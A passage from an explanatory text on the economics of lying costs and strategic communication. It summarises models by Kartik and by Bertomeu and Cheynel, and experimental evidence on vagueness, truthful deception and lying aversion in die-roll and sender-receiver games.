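Silence gains the analyst nothing if the client assumes that a silent analyst's stock is worthless. Telling the exact truth, like staying silent, carries no lying cost, and the client never responds to it with a lower action than he would choose after silence. The equilibrium is then the same as before, and no analyst stays silent.

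A model of lying costs needs a rule for vague claims such as "at least 0.4". Kartik suggests judging them by their most favourable interpretation, so the size of the lie is the distance between the true quality and the nearest quality that fits the claim. Saying "at least 0.4" about a stock worth 0.6 is true and has no lying cost, but if the stock is worth 0.2, the claim has the same lying cost as saying it is worth exactly 0.4.

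If the client treats "at least 0.4" just as he would treat "0.4", no analyst gains by being vague. An analyst whose stock is worth less than 0.4 gets the same response from either claim, at the same lying cost. If her stock is worth more, she can state its exact quality, which also carries no lying cost and brings a response at least as good.

The client treats "at least 0.4" as "0.4", which he also discounts for exaggeration. At b = 1 and k = 1, he reads it as 0.07, so an analyst with a stock worth 0.6 who truthfully says "at least 0.4" gets an action of 0.07. Giving the top rating instead would get her 0.54 at a lying cost of only 0.16, so she prefers lying to being vague when lying costs are low.

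There is also always a babbling equilibrium, in which every analyst stays silent, although Kartik notes that standard refinements rule it out when lying has any cost. As in Milgrom's disclosure model, the client has reason to be suspicious only if he knows that the analyst could have been more precise.

### How people use vague words

Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023) tested whether people use vagueness to avoid lying in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*. In their online experiment, 231 students at Washington University in St. Louis each saw a random whole number from 1 to 10, reported it, and earned half the reported number in dollars. In one task they had to report a single number. In the other they could tick several numbers, and a computer picked one of them to set the payment. Someone who drew a 3 could tick both 3 and 10, which avoided a lie and paid $3.25 on average, compared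 with $1.50 for reporting only the 3.

In sessions where the experimenters knew who had sent each report, 75% of participants sent a vague message. In anonymous sessions, 48% did so when the experimenters could see the numbers drawn and 51% when they could not.

In the sessions with visible draws, 43.3% of the 97 participants lied when they had to give a single number and 30.9% lied when they could be vague. The average report still rose from 7.62 to 8.13 when vagueness was allowed. The 51 people who told the truth in both tasks raised their average report from 5.6 to 6.9 by adding higher numbers to the true one.

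Another 16 people lied only when they had to be precise. When they could be vague, they told the truth and accepted a lower average report, 8.7 instead of 9.9. Luck probably explains part of this, because their average draw was about 4.9 when they had to be precise and 7.2 when they could be vague, which left them less to gain from lying. The overall fall in lying is better evidence, since the average draw across all participants was similar in the two tasks.

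Participants almost never ticked a number below the one they had drawn, so Kartik's suspicious client, by assuming that the lowest number was the true one, would have been right about at least 42 of the 47 vague messages. But nobody had to act on these messages, so the senders had no suspicious reader to worry about. Participants whom the experimenters could identify ticked more numbers in their vague messages (2.8 on average, compared with 2.1 for the others), and about half of those messages were unbroken ranges. Sun and Papadokonstantaki suggest that a message such as "3 or 10" looked too obviously self-serving.

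Readers who do have to act may be less suspicious than Kartik assumes. In the experiment in *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (2011), a leader knew the value of contributing to a joint project and a follower did not. At an intermediate value, the two faced a prisoner's dilemma, so the leader had a reason to hide it. Leaders who had to be precise often lied about this value by exaggerating. Leaders who could be vague were vague mainly when the value was intermediate, so their vagueness gave it away. Followers did not seem to notice, and they kept contributing. (Both sides benefited, so this particular failure of suspicion did no harm.)

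*Deceptive Communication* (2021) likewise finds that senders would rather evade the truth than lie outright, especially if they can tell part of the truth. Receivers in the experiment responded strongly to the wording. A penalty for literal falsehood could therefore lead many senders to switch to evasive statements, which some receivers would not discount enough.

### Telling the truth in order to mislead

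A sender can even try to mislead with a precise, true statement, if she expects the receiver not to believe it. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, looked for this in an experiment in Jena with 285 pairs of people. Only the sender knew what two options would pay. She told the receiver which option would earn him more, truthfully or not, and he then chose one. He never learned what the other option would have paid. Sutter also asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose.

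| Sender's gain if the receiver picks the worse option for himself | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Senders who told the truth but expected him to pick the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €1 | 44% | 25% |
| €1 | €10 | 35% | 28% |
| €10 | €10 | 59% | 32% |

When senders had €10 to gain, 41% told the truth, but only about a fifth of them expected the receiver to follow their advice. Counting only false messages would have missed a large share of the senders who hoped to profit from the receiver's mistake.

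A sender can expect to be disbelieved without wanting to be, so Sutter repeated the experiment with teams of two or three and filmed the senders' discussions. Only 16 of the 68 sender teams lied, which makes teams look more honest than individuals. But 37 of the 52 truthful teams expected the receivers to choose the worse option. On film, 34 of these 37 argued that the truth would earn them more because the receivers would not believe it.

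The trick mostly did not work. Individual receivers followed the message 72% of the time and could not tell true messages from false ones, so most people who heard the truth presumably acted on it. By Sobel's definition, these senders meant to deceive but did not, since the false message would have left receivers further from the truth. Sutter also notes that the trick depends on having two options and directly opposed interests. With a third option, a receiver who disbelieves the message does not know which of the other two to pick.

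Experiments give conflicting evidence about which cost people feel. *Deceptive Communication* attributes evasion to a dislike of deceiving others and of seeming deceptive. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) cites a 2008 experiment by Christoph Vanberg that found evidence for a preference for keeping one's word rather than guilt about misleading someone. If people mind only breaking their word, making them more averse to lying will not stop them from misleading others with the truth.

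### When the prescribed words are inaccurate

So far we have assumed that the literal truth is the most accurate thing an analyst can say. Bertomeu and Cheynel drop this assumption and give the sender separate costs for saying something false and for misleading the receiver.

Suppose the client wants to know t, the profit a company can sustain, measured from the industry average. Reporting rules prescribe the figure t + x, where x is the error in the prescribed wording. If the rules count a one-off gain, for example, the prescribed figure may be 3 when sustainable profit is only 2. The analyst knows both t and x. The client sees only her report, m, and his action a is his best estimate of t. She wants this estimate to be as high as possible, so her payoff is

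a − (k/2)(m − t − x)² − (d/2)(a − t)².

The second term is her lying cost, measured from the prescribed figure, and the third is her deception cost, with intensity d. If she reports 2 in the example, she bears a lying cost even though 2 is the number he wants to know. Bertomeu and Cheynel give the example of a job applicant whose grades and degrees do not fully reflect their ability.

Let t and x be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Bertomeu and Cheynel look for equilibria in which the client's estimate rises by a constant β for each extra unit in the report. If d is zero, the analyst exaggerates until the cost of going further equals β, so she reports t + x + β/k. The client deducts β/k and is left with t + x. Half of the variance in this figure is error, so his estimate is half the figure (β = ½), and half of his original uncertainty remains. Raising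 k reduces the exaggeration, which he was already deducting, but leaves x in the report.

If d is above zero, the analyst has a reason to correct x. Combining her best report with the client's correct reading of it gives

dβ² + (2k − d)β − k = 0,

and the average overstatement is again β/k. Solving this for several penalties gives:

| Lying cost k | Deception cost d | Share of x left in the report | Remaining variance of t | Average overstatement | Analyst's expected loss from penalties |
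|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 11% | 0.01 | 9.1 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 72% | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1 | 97% | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 10 | 11% | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

With d = 1, a higher lying cost makes reports less informative. Every correction the analyst makes for x counts as a lie under the rules, so she corrects less of the error when the lying cost is higher. A higher deception cost makes reports more informative. It also slightly increases the exaggeration, because the client responds more strongly to a more informative report, so the analyst gains more by inflating it.

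The remaining variance depends only on the ratio of k to d. A client could therefore get the same information by cutting k to 0.1 or by raising d to 10. Raising d leaves the analyst much better off, with an average overstatement of 0.91 instead of 9.1 and a loss about a fifth as large.

A deception cost of this kind works like a shared interest. Apart from terms that the analyst cannot affect, her payoff is the same as

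−(d/2)(a − t − 1/d)² − (k/2)(m − t − x)²,

so this is the familiar game on an open-ended scale, with a bias of 1/d, a cost intensity of k/d and an inaccurate language. Bertomeu and Cheynel accordingly suggest that the deception cost can stand for joint ownership or common goals as well as a bad conscience. A seller who keeps a stake in the company, for example, loses money if the buyer makes bad decisions because of her report. Unlike in Eilat and Neeman's model, the analyst does bear this cost in equilibrium, since the error she leaves in the report still misleads the client.

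Bertomeu and Cheynel find that a very high d and a moderate k reveal nearly everything at the lowest cost to the sender. In this example the best k is 1, and the analyst's loss approaches 1 as d rises. The best k is lower when the language is less accurate.

The analyst may even do better with no lying cost. At k = 0 the game is cheap talk with a bias of 1/d. As d rises, the intervals become so fine that the client learns almost everything, and the analyst's loss approaches 0.89 in this example, slightly less than with the best lying cost. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that when the sender knows t exactly, as here, a lying cost benefits her near full revelation only if the standard deviation of t is more than about 1.13 times that of x. They compare only linear equilibria with interval equilibria, so some other form of communication might do better than both.

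### When the standard of honesty is private

An analyst may also follow a standard that the client can't see, such as the private valuation model in Bertomeu's *Private Languages*. Suppose the analyst wants the action t + b, her valuation model gives t + x, and k measures the cost of departing from that output. With the same variances as before, the equation for β is the one above with d = 1, so the remaining variance is again 0.01, 0.28 and 0.48 for k = 0.1, 1 and 10, whatever the bias. A firm that holds its analysts more strictly to their own models would make their forecasts less informative, because more of each model's error would reach the client.

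The analyst may still want the stricter rule. If her bias is small, she and the client both prefer a low k, because both lose when his estimate is wrong. If her bias is large, the cost of exaggerating matters more to her, so she prefers a high k, which reduces that cost.

Even a reference point unrelated to the stock can help the client learn about the stock. Suppose the analyst's reference point is a random number y with a variance of 1, independent of t, and that k = 1. In one equilibrium, she reports (t + y)/2 + b. The client deducts b and acts on (t + y)/2, which removes half of his uncertainty. This works because an analyst with a better stock wants a higher action, so she reports a higher number for any given reference point. The result is fragile, however. When t and y are normally distributed, k times the variance of y must exactly equal the variance of t, or the only linear equilibrium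 is uninformative.

Analysts often give both a price target and a label such as "buy" or "hold". Bertomeu treats the label as cheap talk and assumes that the analyst chooses it before she sees her model's output. With b = 0.5, k = 1 and the same variances, a choice between two labels alone leaves 66% of the client's uncertainty, and a price target alone leaves 28%. Both parties do better with a label and a price target than with either alone.

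When the bias is very small, labels alone are best. They can then be so precise that a number adds little. Adding a number also makes the higher label more attractive to analysts near the boundary between two labels, so the labels have to become broader to keep these analysts honest. This loses more information than the number adds. An organisation whose members want nearly the same thing may therefore do better without a formal reporting standard.

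### Should penalties target falsehood or its effect?

Literal falsehood is easier to establish, because an inspector can compare a statement with the records without finding out what anyone believed. Bertomeu and Cheynel point out that the US Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company's material misstatement without evidence that investors relied on it, and that a perjury conviction does not require proof that the lie worked. But damages at trial usually require proof that the misstatement caused a loss.

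Penalties for falsehood also protect credulous people, who take reports literally. With d = 1 and k = 0.1, a credulous client would have an average squared error of about 83, compared with 1 if he ignored the report. At k = 1 his error would be about 0.93. The penalties that are best for a sophisticated client could therefore do great harm to a credulous one.

The case for penalising the misleading effect is that senders can mislead in many ways without saying anything false. A higher penalty for lying would not have affected the participants who ticked "3 and 10", or the teams that told the truth because they hoped receivers would disbelieve it. Such a penalty also discourages a sender from correcting a prescribed figure she knows is wrong.

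But the effect of a statement depends on the listener as well as the speaker. In the earlier forecasting example, the client expects exaggeration, so he acts on 1.5 when the analyst honestly forecasts a profit of 2. A penalty for misleading him would therefore punish her honest forecast but not her usual exaggerated one. Whoever imposes the penalty would also have to prove what the client believed and what the analyst knew, which is much harder than proving that a number was wrong.

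The choice between the two should therefore depend heavily on how well the words fit the facts. If the prescribed wording is accurate, a strong penalty for falsehood brings reports close to the truth on an open-ended scale, and there is little reason to attempt the difficult task of judging beliefs. If the wording is poor and readers are sophisticated, penalising literal falsehood mainly enforces the wording's errors. Combining a high deception cost with a moderate lying cost limits both problems. With d = 10 and k = 1, a sophisticated client learns nearly everything, and a credulous one still does slightly better than if he ignored the report.

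Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider a penalty for statements that are both false and misleading, which would be lenient towards a false statement that misled nobody. The penalty is the size of the lie multiplied by the error in the client's estimate. If it were the only penalty, the analyst would leave exactly half of x in her report, however heavy the penalty was. In the example with unit variances, the remaining variance would be 0.15, compared with 0.50 under a lying cost alone.

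The formula is hard to take literally because the product is negative, and so rewards the analyst, when she overstates and the client's estimate is too low. On its own, the scheme would reward her on average. Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore combine it with the penalties for lying and deception, and limit it so that the total is never negative. They show that the client can then learn almost everything while the analyst's expected loss approaches zero, but only if the deception cost is extremely high. Imposing that cost again requires someone to judge what the client believed.

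## Do people give up money to avoid lying?

Lying aversion could support communication where nothing else does, because it works even when no one inspects or documents what people claim. To measure it, economists remove every other reason for honesty, including any risk of detection, and see whether people still turn down money. Most do, and across 90 studies participants gave up between two thirds and three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. People seem to dislike looking like liars as well as lying, and this affects which lies they tell.

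### A die that nobody else sees

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) introduced the standard method in *Lies in Disguise*. Between 2004 and 2007, they gave students in Zurich a die at the end of other experiments and asked them to roll it, remember the first number and enter it on a computer. Reporting a number from 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs (about $0.80 each), and reporting a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. They also invited participants to roll again to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing could not reveal whether someone had lied.

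Nobody can tell whether a particular student who claims 5 francs really rolled a 5. But each number should come up 16.7% of the time, so lying shows up in the reports of a large group. The 389 students who were taking part for the first time reported:

| Payoff in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

If nobody lied in order to earn nothing, the 6.4% who reported a payoff of zero were all honest, even though they had the most to gain from lying. A roll of 6 paid zero and comes up one time in six, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate the honest share at six times 6.4%, or 39%. To estimate the share who would always claim the maximum of 5 francs, they subtract the 16.7% expected to roll a 5 from the 35% who claimed that amount. They then add back the people who rolled a 5 but would have claimed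 5 francs whatever they rolled, which gives at most 22%.

More surprisingly, at least about a tenth of the students claimed 4 francs after rolling something else, although claiming 5 would have paid more and been just as safe. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate the share of these *partial liars* at about 20%.

These estimates are rough. The honest share depends on just 25 students who reported zero, so sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 24% to 53%. About a fifth of the students don't fit any of the three groups, perhaps because some people would lie after one roll but not after another.

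The pattern held under several changes to the procedure. Tripling the payoffs made no clear difference. Neither did letting participants take their coins from an envelope, seal up the rest and drop it in a box by the door, so that the experimenters could not tell who had claimed what. However, some of the restraint may have had nothing to do with honesty. When 34 other students could choose a payoff from 0 to 5 francs without rolling a die, five of them took less than 5 francs.

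### What 90 studies found

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines 90 studies that used this method with dice, coins or draws from an urn, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. It rescales the reports so that an entirely honest group would average 0 and a group in which everyone claimed the maximum would average 1. The actual average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The Zurich students averaged about 0.41.

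The average of 0.234 counts every decision equally. About a quarter of the participants reported many times; they made nearly nine tenths of the decisions and tended to claim less. Counting every person equally raises the average to 0.321, so two thirds is a better estimate of what someone gives up when reporting only once.

The most that participants could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Comparing different studies, Abeler and colleagues found that each extra dollar at stake lowered the average by 0.005. Within studies that varied the stakes, each extra dollar raised the average by 0.003. Even if that increase held for every dollar, raising the stakes by $50 would add only 0.15 and leave the average far below 1.

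The pattern of reports was also similar from study to study. People reported higher payoffs more often than lower ones, but in almost every treatment some reported the lowest. In almost every treatment with six possible outcomes, people reported the second-highest payoff more often than chance would produce. Only 3.6% of people who reported a series of coin tosses claimed the winning side every time.

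### Doubts about the evidence

Averages over such varied experiments can mislead. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), in *Meaningless Means #3*, examined another large meta-analysis, published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2019. It estimated that 52% of people lied in tasks with more than two outcomes and 30% in tasks with two. But it counted one study, which offered people a Lindt chocolate for reporting the right side of a coin, as 48 separate experiments. Counting that study once would have raised the 30% to 35%. In another study, the estimate that everyone had lied depended on only about four of the 60 people, the number expected by chance to toss no tails in four flips.

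The meta-analysts corrected some errors and still found a gap: 50% versus 30%. The chocolate study is also among the 90 that Abeler and colleagues combined, but it has little effect on their average because it supplies only about 3% of their participants. The critics' broader point still applies to both projects, because the averages depend on which experiments researchers happened to run.

Small stakes are a more serious concern. Participants could gain only about $4.50 on average by lying, and even $50 is far less than a manager might gain by misstating a company's profits. The *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis also listed the size of the reward among the factors that affect dishonesty. The near-flat response to stakes is good evidence about sums of up to $50, but it may not hold for sums large enough to change someone's life.

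The studies' reliance on students probably makes people look less honest than they are. Students made up 58% of participants in the 90 studies and scored about 0.1 higher than other people. Age may explain part of the difference. According to *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the *Psychological Bulletin* results, the probability of lying falls from about 47% at age 20 to 35% at age 60.

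Some participants may also have suspected that someone was watching. People who reported by telephone or online, where no hidden camera could have seen the die, behaved much like those in laboratories. But claims were somewhat higher when participants predicted a toss silently and then said whether they had been right, so no one else could know the truth. In Zurich, among 111 people who took part twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%, and the estimated share of honest people was only 27% the second time. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi accept that some people may have worried about detection at first. This worry would explain part of the honesty, but probably not most of it, since Abeler and colleagues found that claims barely rose when people reported many times within one experiment.

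Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited but consistent with the laboratory results. Abeler and colleagues cite studies in which people who cheated in these tasks were also more likely to misbehave at school or cheat on public transport. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi cite a field study of newspapers sold from an unattended box. More than 30% of customers paid something, but on average they paid only a third of the price.

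### What people might be trying to avoid

Suppose a participant's true payoff is t and she reports r. Her utility could have four parts:

r − c − k(r − t)² − wλ(r).

The first three parts are the money, the fixed lying cost (which applies only if r differs from t) and the growing lying cost. The last part is an *image cost*, where λ(r) is the probability that a report of r is a lie, given how everyone reports, and w measures how much she minds that people might think she lied.

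Honest people bear image costs too, so an image cost is not a lying cost in the sense used so far. A student who rolled a 5 and reports it looks as suspicious as one who lied about rolling it. An image cost alone therefore gives people with different rolls no reason to make different reports. Abeler and colleagues find that people who cared only about money and image would often all make the same report, which never happened in the 90 studies.

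Partial lies look like a sign of image concerns, because claiming 4 francs seems less suspicious than claiming 5. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi argued that simple lying costs could not produce the extra claims of 4. For example, if people added a fixed amount to their true payoff, those who had earned 4 would claim 5, offsetting those who moved up to 4.

But a fixed cost and a growing cost can together produce extra 4s. Suppose c = 1.4, k = 1/6 and w = 0. Overstating by 3 francs then gains a participant 3 and costs her 2.9, so it is just worthwhile. Every other lie costs more than it gains. Participants with true payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 therefore claim 3, 4 and 5, while those who earned 3 or 4 can't overstate by 3 and so tell the truth. Twice as many people report 4 as would if everyone were truthful. Abeler and colleagues prove that lying costs can reproduce all the main patterns in the 90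 studies, but so can several quite different motives, so they ran new experiments to distinguish between them.

### Experiments that separate the motives

In one experiment, participants privately drew a chip worth £4 or £10 and reported its value. In one group 10% of the chips were worth £10, and in the other 60% were. Reporting a £4 chip as £10 earned an extra £6 in both groups, so a cost that depends only on the lie itself should have deterred the same share of people in each. An image cost should have deterred fewer people in the 60% group, where a claim of £10 is more believable.

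| | 10% of chips worth £10 | 60% of chips worth £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 146 | 328 |
| Expected draws of £4 | 131 | 131 |
| Reports of £4 | 80 | 43 |
| Share who lied after drawing £4 | 39% | 67% |
| Share of £10 claims that were false | 77% | 31% |

(The last two rows assume that nobody who drew £10 reported £4.) People lied much more often when the lie was easier to believe, even though their pay didn't depend on anyone believing it. The Bayes factor of a £10 claim fell from about 2.6 to 1.5.

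Another experiment tested whether people lie more when they think others do. Abeler and colleagues asked 340 participants to imagine that either few or many people in an earlier group had claimed £10. Imagining many rather than few raised participants' estimates of how many people really claim it from 41% to 62%. In their own reports, 55% of those who imagined few claimed £10, compared with 49% of those who imagined many. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 15 percentage points or more. The result is therefore evidence against a strong tendency to copy other liars, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

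One experiment varied whether the experimenters could learn the true number. The first group drew a chip numbered from 1 to 10 in private, as usual. The second group drew a number on a computer that recorded it, and was supposed to take that many pounds from an envelope of ten £1 coins. The experimenters could later see whether the person at each desk had taken too much, but they did not know who had sat there. The second group took considerably less than the first group claimed, although its members faced no punishment for taking too much.

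Nobody in the recorded group took less than the number they had drawn. This counts against several other explanations, such as a dislike of unequal pay, a wish not to seem greedy, or random mistakes, because each would lead some people to understate their draw.

Of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered, all but two predict that recording the number makes no difference. The two that remain both combine a lying cost with a concern for reputation. In one, people mind being thought to have lied this time, and in the other, they mind being thought of as someone who finds lying easy. The explanations ruled out include a lying cost by itself, a lying cost that shrinks when other people lie, and guilt about disappointing others.

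Abeler and colleagues could rule out only the explanations they had formalised. In *Lies in Disguise*, a theoretical paper with the same title as the Zurich study, Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016) propose that people care about how much others think they cheated, rather than whether they cheated at all. Their model can also account for the original die-roll results.

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, used a similar comparison to study partial lies. In their experiment, too, participants drew a number and were paid based only on the number they reported. Liars most often claimed the maximum, but a larger share of them lied partially when the experimenter could not verify the number drawn, and when the highest number was less likely to come up.

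An image cost explains both results. If the experimenter can see the number, any lie is obvious, so claiming 9 is no more credible than claiming 10. If the number is private, claiming 9 may attract less suspicion, especially when few people could really have drawn a 10. A cost that depended only on the size of the lie would have led to the same partial lies in every version.

### Is the cost fixed or does it grow?

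Abeler and colleagues show that a simple version of the utility function fits the results of six-sided die tasks well. They use payoffs from 1 to 6 and leave out the size of the lie, so k = 0. Everyone has a fixed lying cost of 3, and w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. In equilibrium, about 37% of claims of 6 and about 15% of claims of 5 are false, and all lower claims are true.

Participants whose true payoff is 1 gain 5 by claiming 6, at a cost of 3 plus 0.37w. Claiming 5 gains them 4, at a cost of 3 plus 0.15w. Those who care least about their image, with w below about 4.5, therefore claim 6. Those with w between about 4.5 and 6.7 claim 5, and the other 44% tell the truth. In this model, partial liars care more about their image than full liars do, but not enough to be honest.

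If the experimenter could see the true payoff, they would know who had lied. Every liar would then bear the full image cost w, which would work like an additional fixed lying cost. In the model, about 4% of all participants would lie in this case, compared with 13% when the payoff is private.

The model predicts that all liars claim the maximum if the experimenter can see the truth, but about 40% of the liars in the recorded group claimed less. Some of them may have had a lying cost that grows with the size of the lie. Others may have been reluctant to take everything, like the students who left money behind when there was no die. The evidence for k is therefore weaker than the evidence for a fixed cost and an image cost.

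The Zurich reports also suggest that a large part of the cost does not depend on the size of the lie. Assuming nobody falsely claimed 3 francs or less, 39% of students told the truth when their true payoff was 0, 43% when it was 1, 69% when it was 2 and 76% when it was 3, so people with more to gain lied more often. If the cost rose in proportion to the gain, each person would either always lie or never lie, and these percentages would all be the same. Both c and the image cost of claiming 5 are the same whatever the true payoff, so they deter small lies more than large ones.

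But a lying cost that is fixed within one task cannot be the same sum of money at all stakes. If people valued their honesty at $3, nearly all of them would lie for $50, and far fewer did in the studies. The cost must rise roughly in line with the stakes, at least up to $50. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that people may feel worse about a lie that earns them more. If c also rises with the gain g in the earlier yes-or-no examples, larger rewards need not make the analyst less truthful.

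People differ in how much lying costs them. In the same task, some claimed the maximum while others turned down 5 francs they could have taken without risk. These differences seem to last. In Zurich, 25 repeat participants claimed 3 francs or less the second time. Their first reports had been spread almost as evenly as honest rolls would be.

It is less clear which part of the cost varies from person to person. Abeler and colleagues give everyone the same fixed cost and let the image concern vary, while Gneezy and colleagues do the reverse, and both approaches fit the evidence. The difference matters if nobody will ever discover or suspect a lie, because only the aversion to lying itself would then remain.

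For people, then, a fixed cost that varies from person to person is a better starting point than Kartik's cost, which begins near zero and grows smoothly with the size of the lie. But Kartik's results depend on the cost of very small lies, which these tasks cannot measure. On a six-sided die, the smallest possible lie is a fifth of the scale. Someone who would never report 1 franc instead of 0 might still round a forecast of 0.57 up to 0.6.

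## Does lying aversion make reports more informative when someone acts on them?

In a die-roll task, the experimenter pays whatever the participant reports, whereas a client can doubt an analyst's rating. An analyst who expects doubt may lie or tell the truth for reasons unrelated to disliking lies. Experiments with a real receiver find more honesty than cheap-talk theory predicts, but much of this honesty seems to come from senders misjudging how receivers will respond, and receivers often gain little from it.

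### Lying to someone who will lose by it

Uri Gneezy ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2005, using the two-option game that Sutter later used. Only the sender knew what options A and B would pay, and she told the receiver which one would earn him more. Option A always paid him more and option B always paid her more, so she lied if she recommended B. Gneezy had 75 pairs play each of three versions, and 78% of receivers followed the advice.

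In a control game without messages, one player chose between the same two options for both players. Her choice took effect with 80% probability, about the chance that a receiver would follow a recommendation. Choosing B in this game was selfish, but it wasn't a lie. Comparing the two games therefore separates a dislike of lying from concern for the other player.

| Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Senders who lied | Players who chose B in the control game | Lying rate as a share of the control rate |
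|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% | 41% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% | 58% |

In every version, fewer people lied to get B than chose it openly. They also lied less when the lie would cost the receiver more. A lying cost that was the same for everyone could not explain that difference by itself, because the sender's gain is $1 in both of the first two rows. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) argues that guilt can explain Gneezy's results.

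Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, propose a simpler explanation. Some people never lie, and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. The receiver's loss then matters only because it changes how many people want B. If 53% of people are willing to lie, the control game implies lying rates of 35%, 22% and 48%, close to the actual 36%, 17% and 52%. They also ran their own similar experiments and could not reject the hypothesis. This evidence is fairly weak, since the 17% represents only 13 liars and many other hypotheses would also fit.

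If they are right, almost everyone's lying cost is either prohibitive or zero, as in the earlier example in which some analysts with bad stocks would never lie. With 47% of people unwilling to lie, the word "good" would have a Bayes factor of at least 1.9, however much the others stood to gain from lying.

But not everyone who tells the truth in this game gives up money to do so. In Sutter's version, many truthful senders expected the receiver to disbelieve them. Such strategic truth-telling may have been less common in Gneezy's experiment, where 82% of the senders he asked thought the receiver would follow their advice. Even so, the share of senders who gave up money to tell the truth could be well below 47%.

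Honesty by some senders does not always help the receiver. An analyst with a good stock has no reason to lie about it, but every sender in Gneezy's game gains by recommending the wrong option. When about half of them do so, the receiver learns almost nothing from a recommendation. With $10 at stake, the advice was right 48% of the time, about the same as chance.

### More information than theory allows

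Gneezy's receivers didn't know that the sender's interests conflicted with theirs. Receivers did know this in Cai and Wang's (2003) *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, which brought Crawford and Sobel's game into the laboratory. The sender saw a number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message such as "The number I received is 9". The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver wanted the action to equal the number, the sender wanted it to exceed the number by b, and both knew b. Each lost more points the further the action was from the one they wanted. No two players met more than once.

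When b = 0.5, full honesty is an equilibrium because even the smallest lie would overshoot what the sender wants. When b is 1.2 or 2, the most informative equilibrium divides the numbers into two groups. When b is 4, which is half the length of the scale, messages convey no information.

| Bias b | Correlation of number and message: predicted | Actual | Correlation of number and action: predicted | Actual | Receiver's average points: predicted | Actual |
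|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

As the theory predicts, less information got through as the bias grew. But except at the smallest bias, messages followed the true number more closely than predicted, which Cai and Wang call *overcommunication*. Later experiments have repeatedly found it too, including one with Taiwanese participants (Hsieh and Wang 2016, *Cheap Talk Games*). According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of such experiments support the prediction about bias but give little or no support to the interval equilibria. Senders instead tend to send a number higher than the true one, and receivers can learn more from this than the theory predicts.

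The columns for messages exaggerate the effect somewhat. Their predicted values assume that senders who pool choose at random among the numbers in their group, but cheap-talk theory doesn't determine which messages senders use. The correlation between the number and the action doesn't depend on this assumption, and it exceeded the prediction only at b = 4.

Even at b = 4, the extra information did not come mainly from honesty. When the number was below 9, only 16% of messages stated it correctly. Senders who saw a 1 most often claimed 5, which is 4 too high, and 57% of all messages were "9". Receivers discounted messages, but not by enough. When the message was "9", the true number averaged 6.0 and the receivers' action averaged 6.6. When it was "5", the averages were 3.3 and 4.3. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* reanalyses the experiment and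 finds that receivers' average action was biased in every version, which could not happen in equilibrium.

A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could have expected 71.6 points, about six more than receivers actually averaged. One who knew how senders behaved could have earned 76.6. The maximum was 110, so the messages offered about 13% of the possible gain from full information, and receivers lost more by trusting them too much than they gained from this information. In two other sessions, where mistakes reduced payoffs less, receivers at b = 4 did about as well as the theory predicts. Overcommunication therefore did little to help receivers, at least when the conflict was large.

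### Scruples or misjudgment?

Lying costs could explain this pattern. In Kartik's model, where claims have an upper limit, low types exaggerate by an amount the receiver can work out, and high types cluster at the limit. Senders in Cai and Wang's experiment behaved roughly this way.

But people who don't mind lying could also behave this way if they think only a few steps ahead, which economists call *level-k* reasoning. In Cai and Wang's version, the simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe it. A sender one level up expects to be believed, so she adds 4 to the number, up to the maximum of 9. A receiver at that level expects this, and takes "5" to mean 1 and "7" to mean 3. A sender at the next level anticipates that correction and always says "9", and a receiver who expects that ignores her and chooses 5. Some information gets through because many people stop at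 earlier levels, but communication would disappear if everyone reasoned this far.

In a session with 32 people and 31 rounds, Cai and Wang could fit 24 of the senders into such types. Two usually told the truth, eight usually added 4 to the true number, and ten usually said "9". The other four usually sent whatever message was most profitable given how receivers behaved. The honest strategy earned about 23 points per round, and the most profitable one earned 50. Cai and Wang treat the two honest senders as naive, but people who refused to lie would have behaved the same way.

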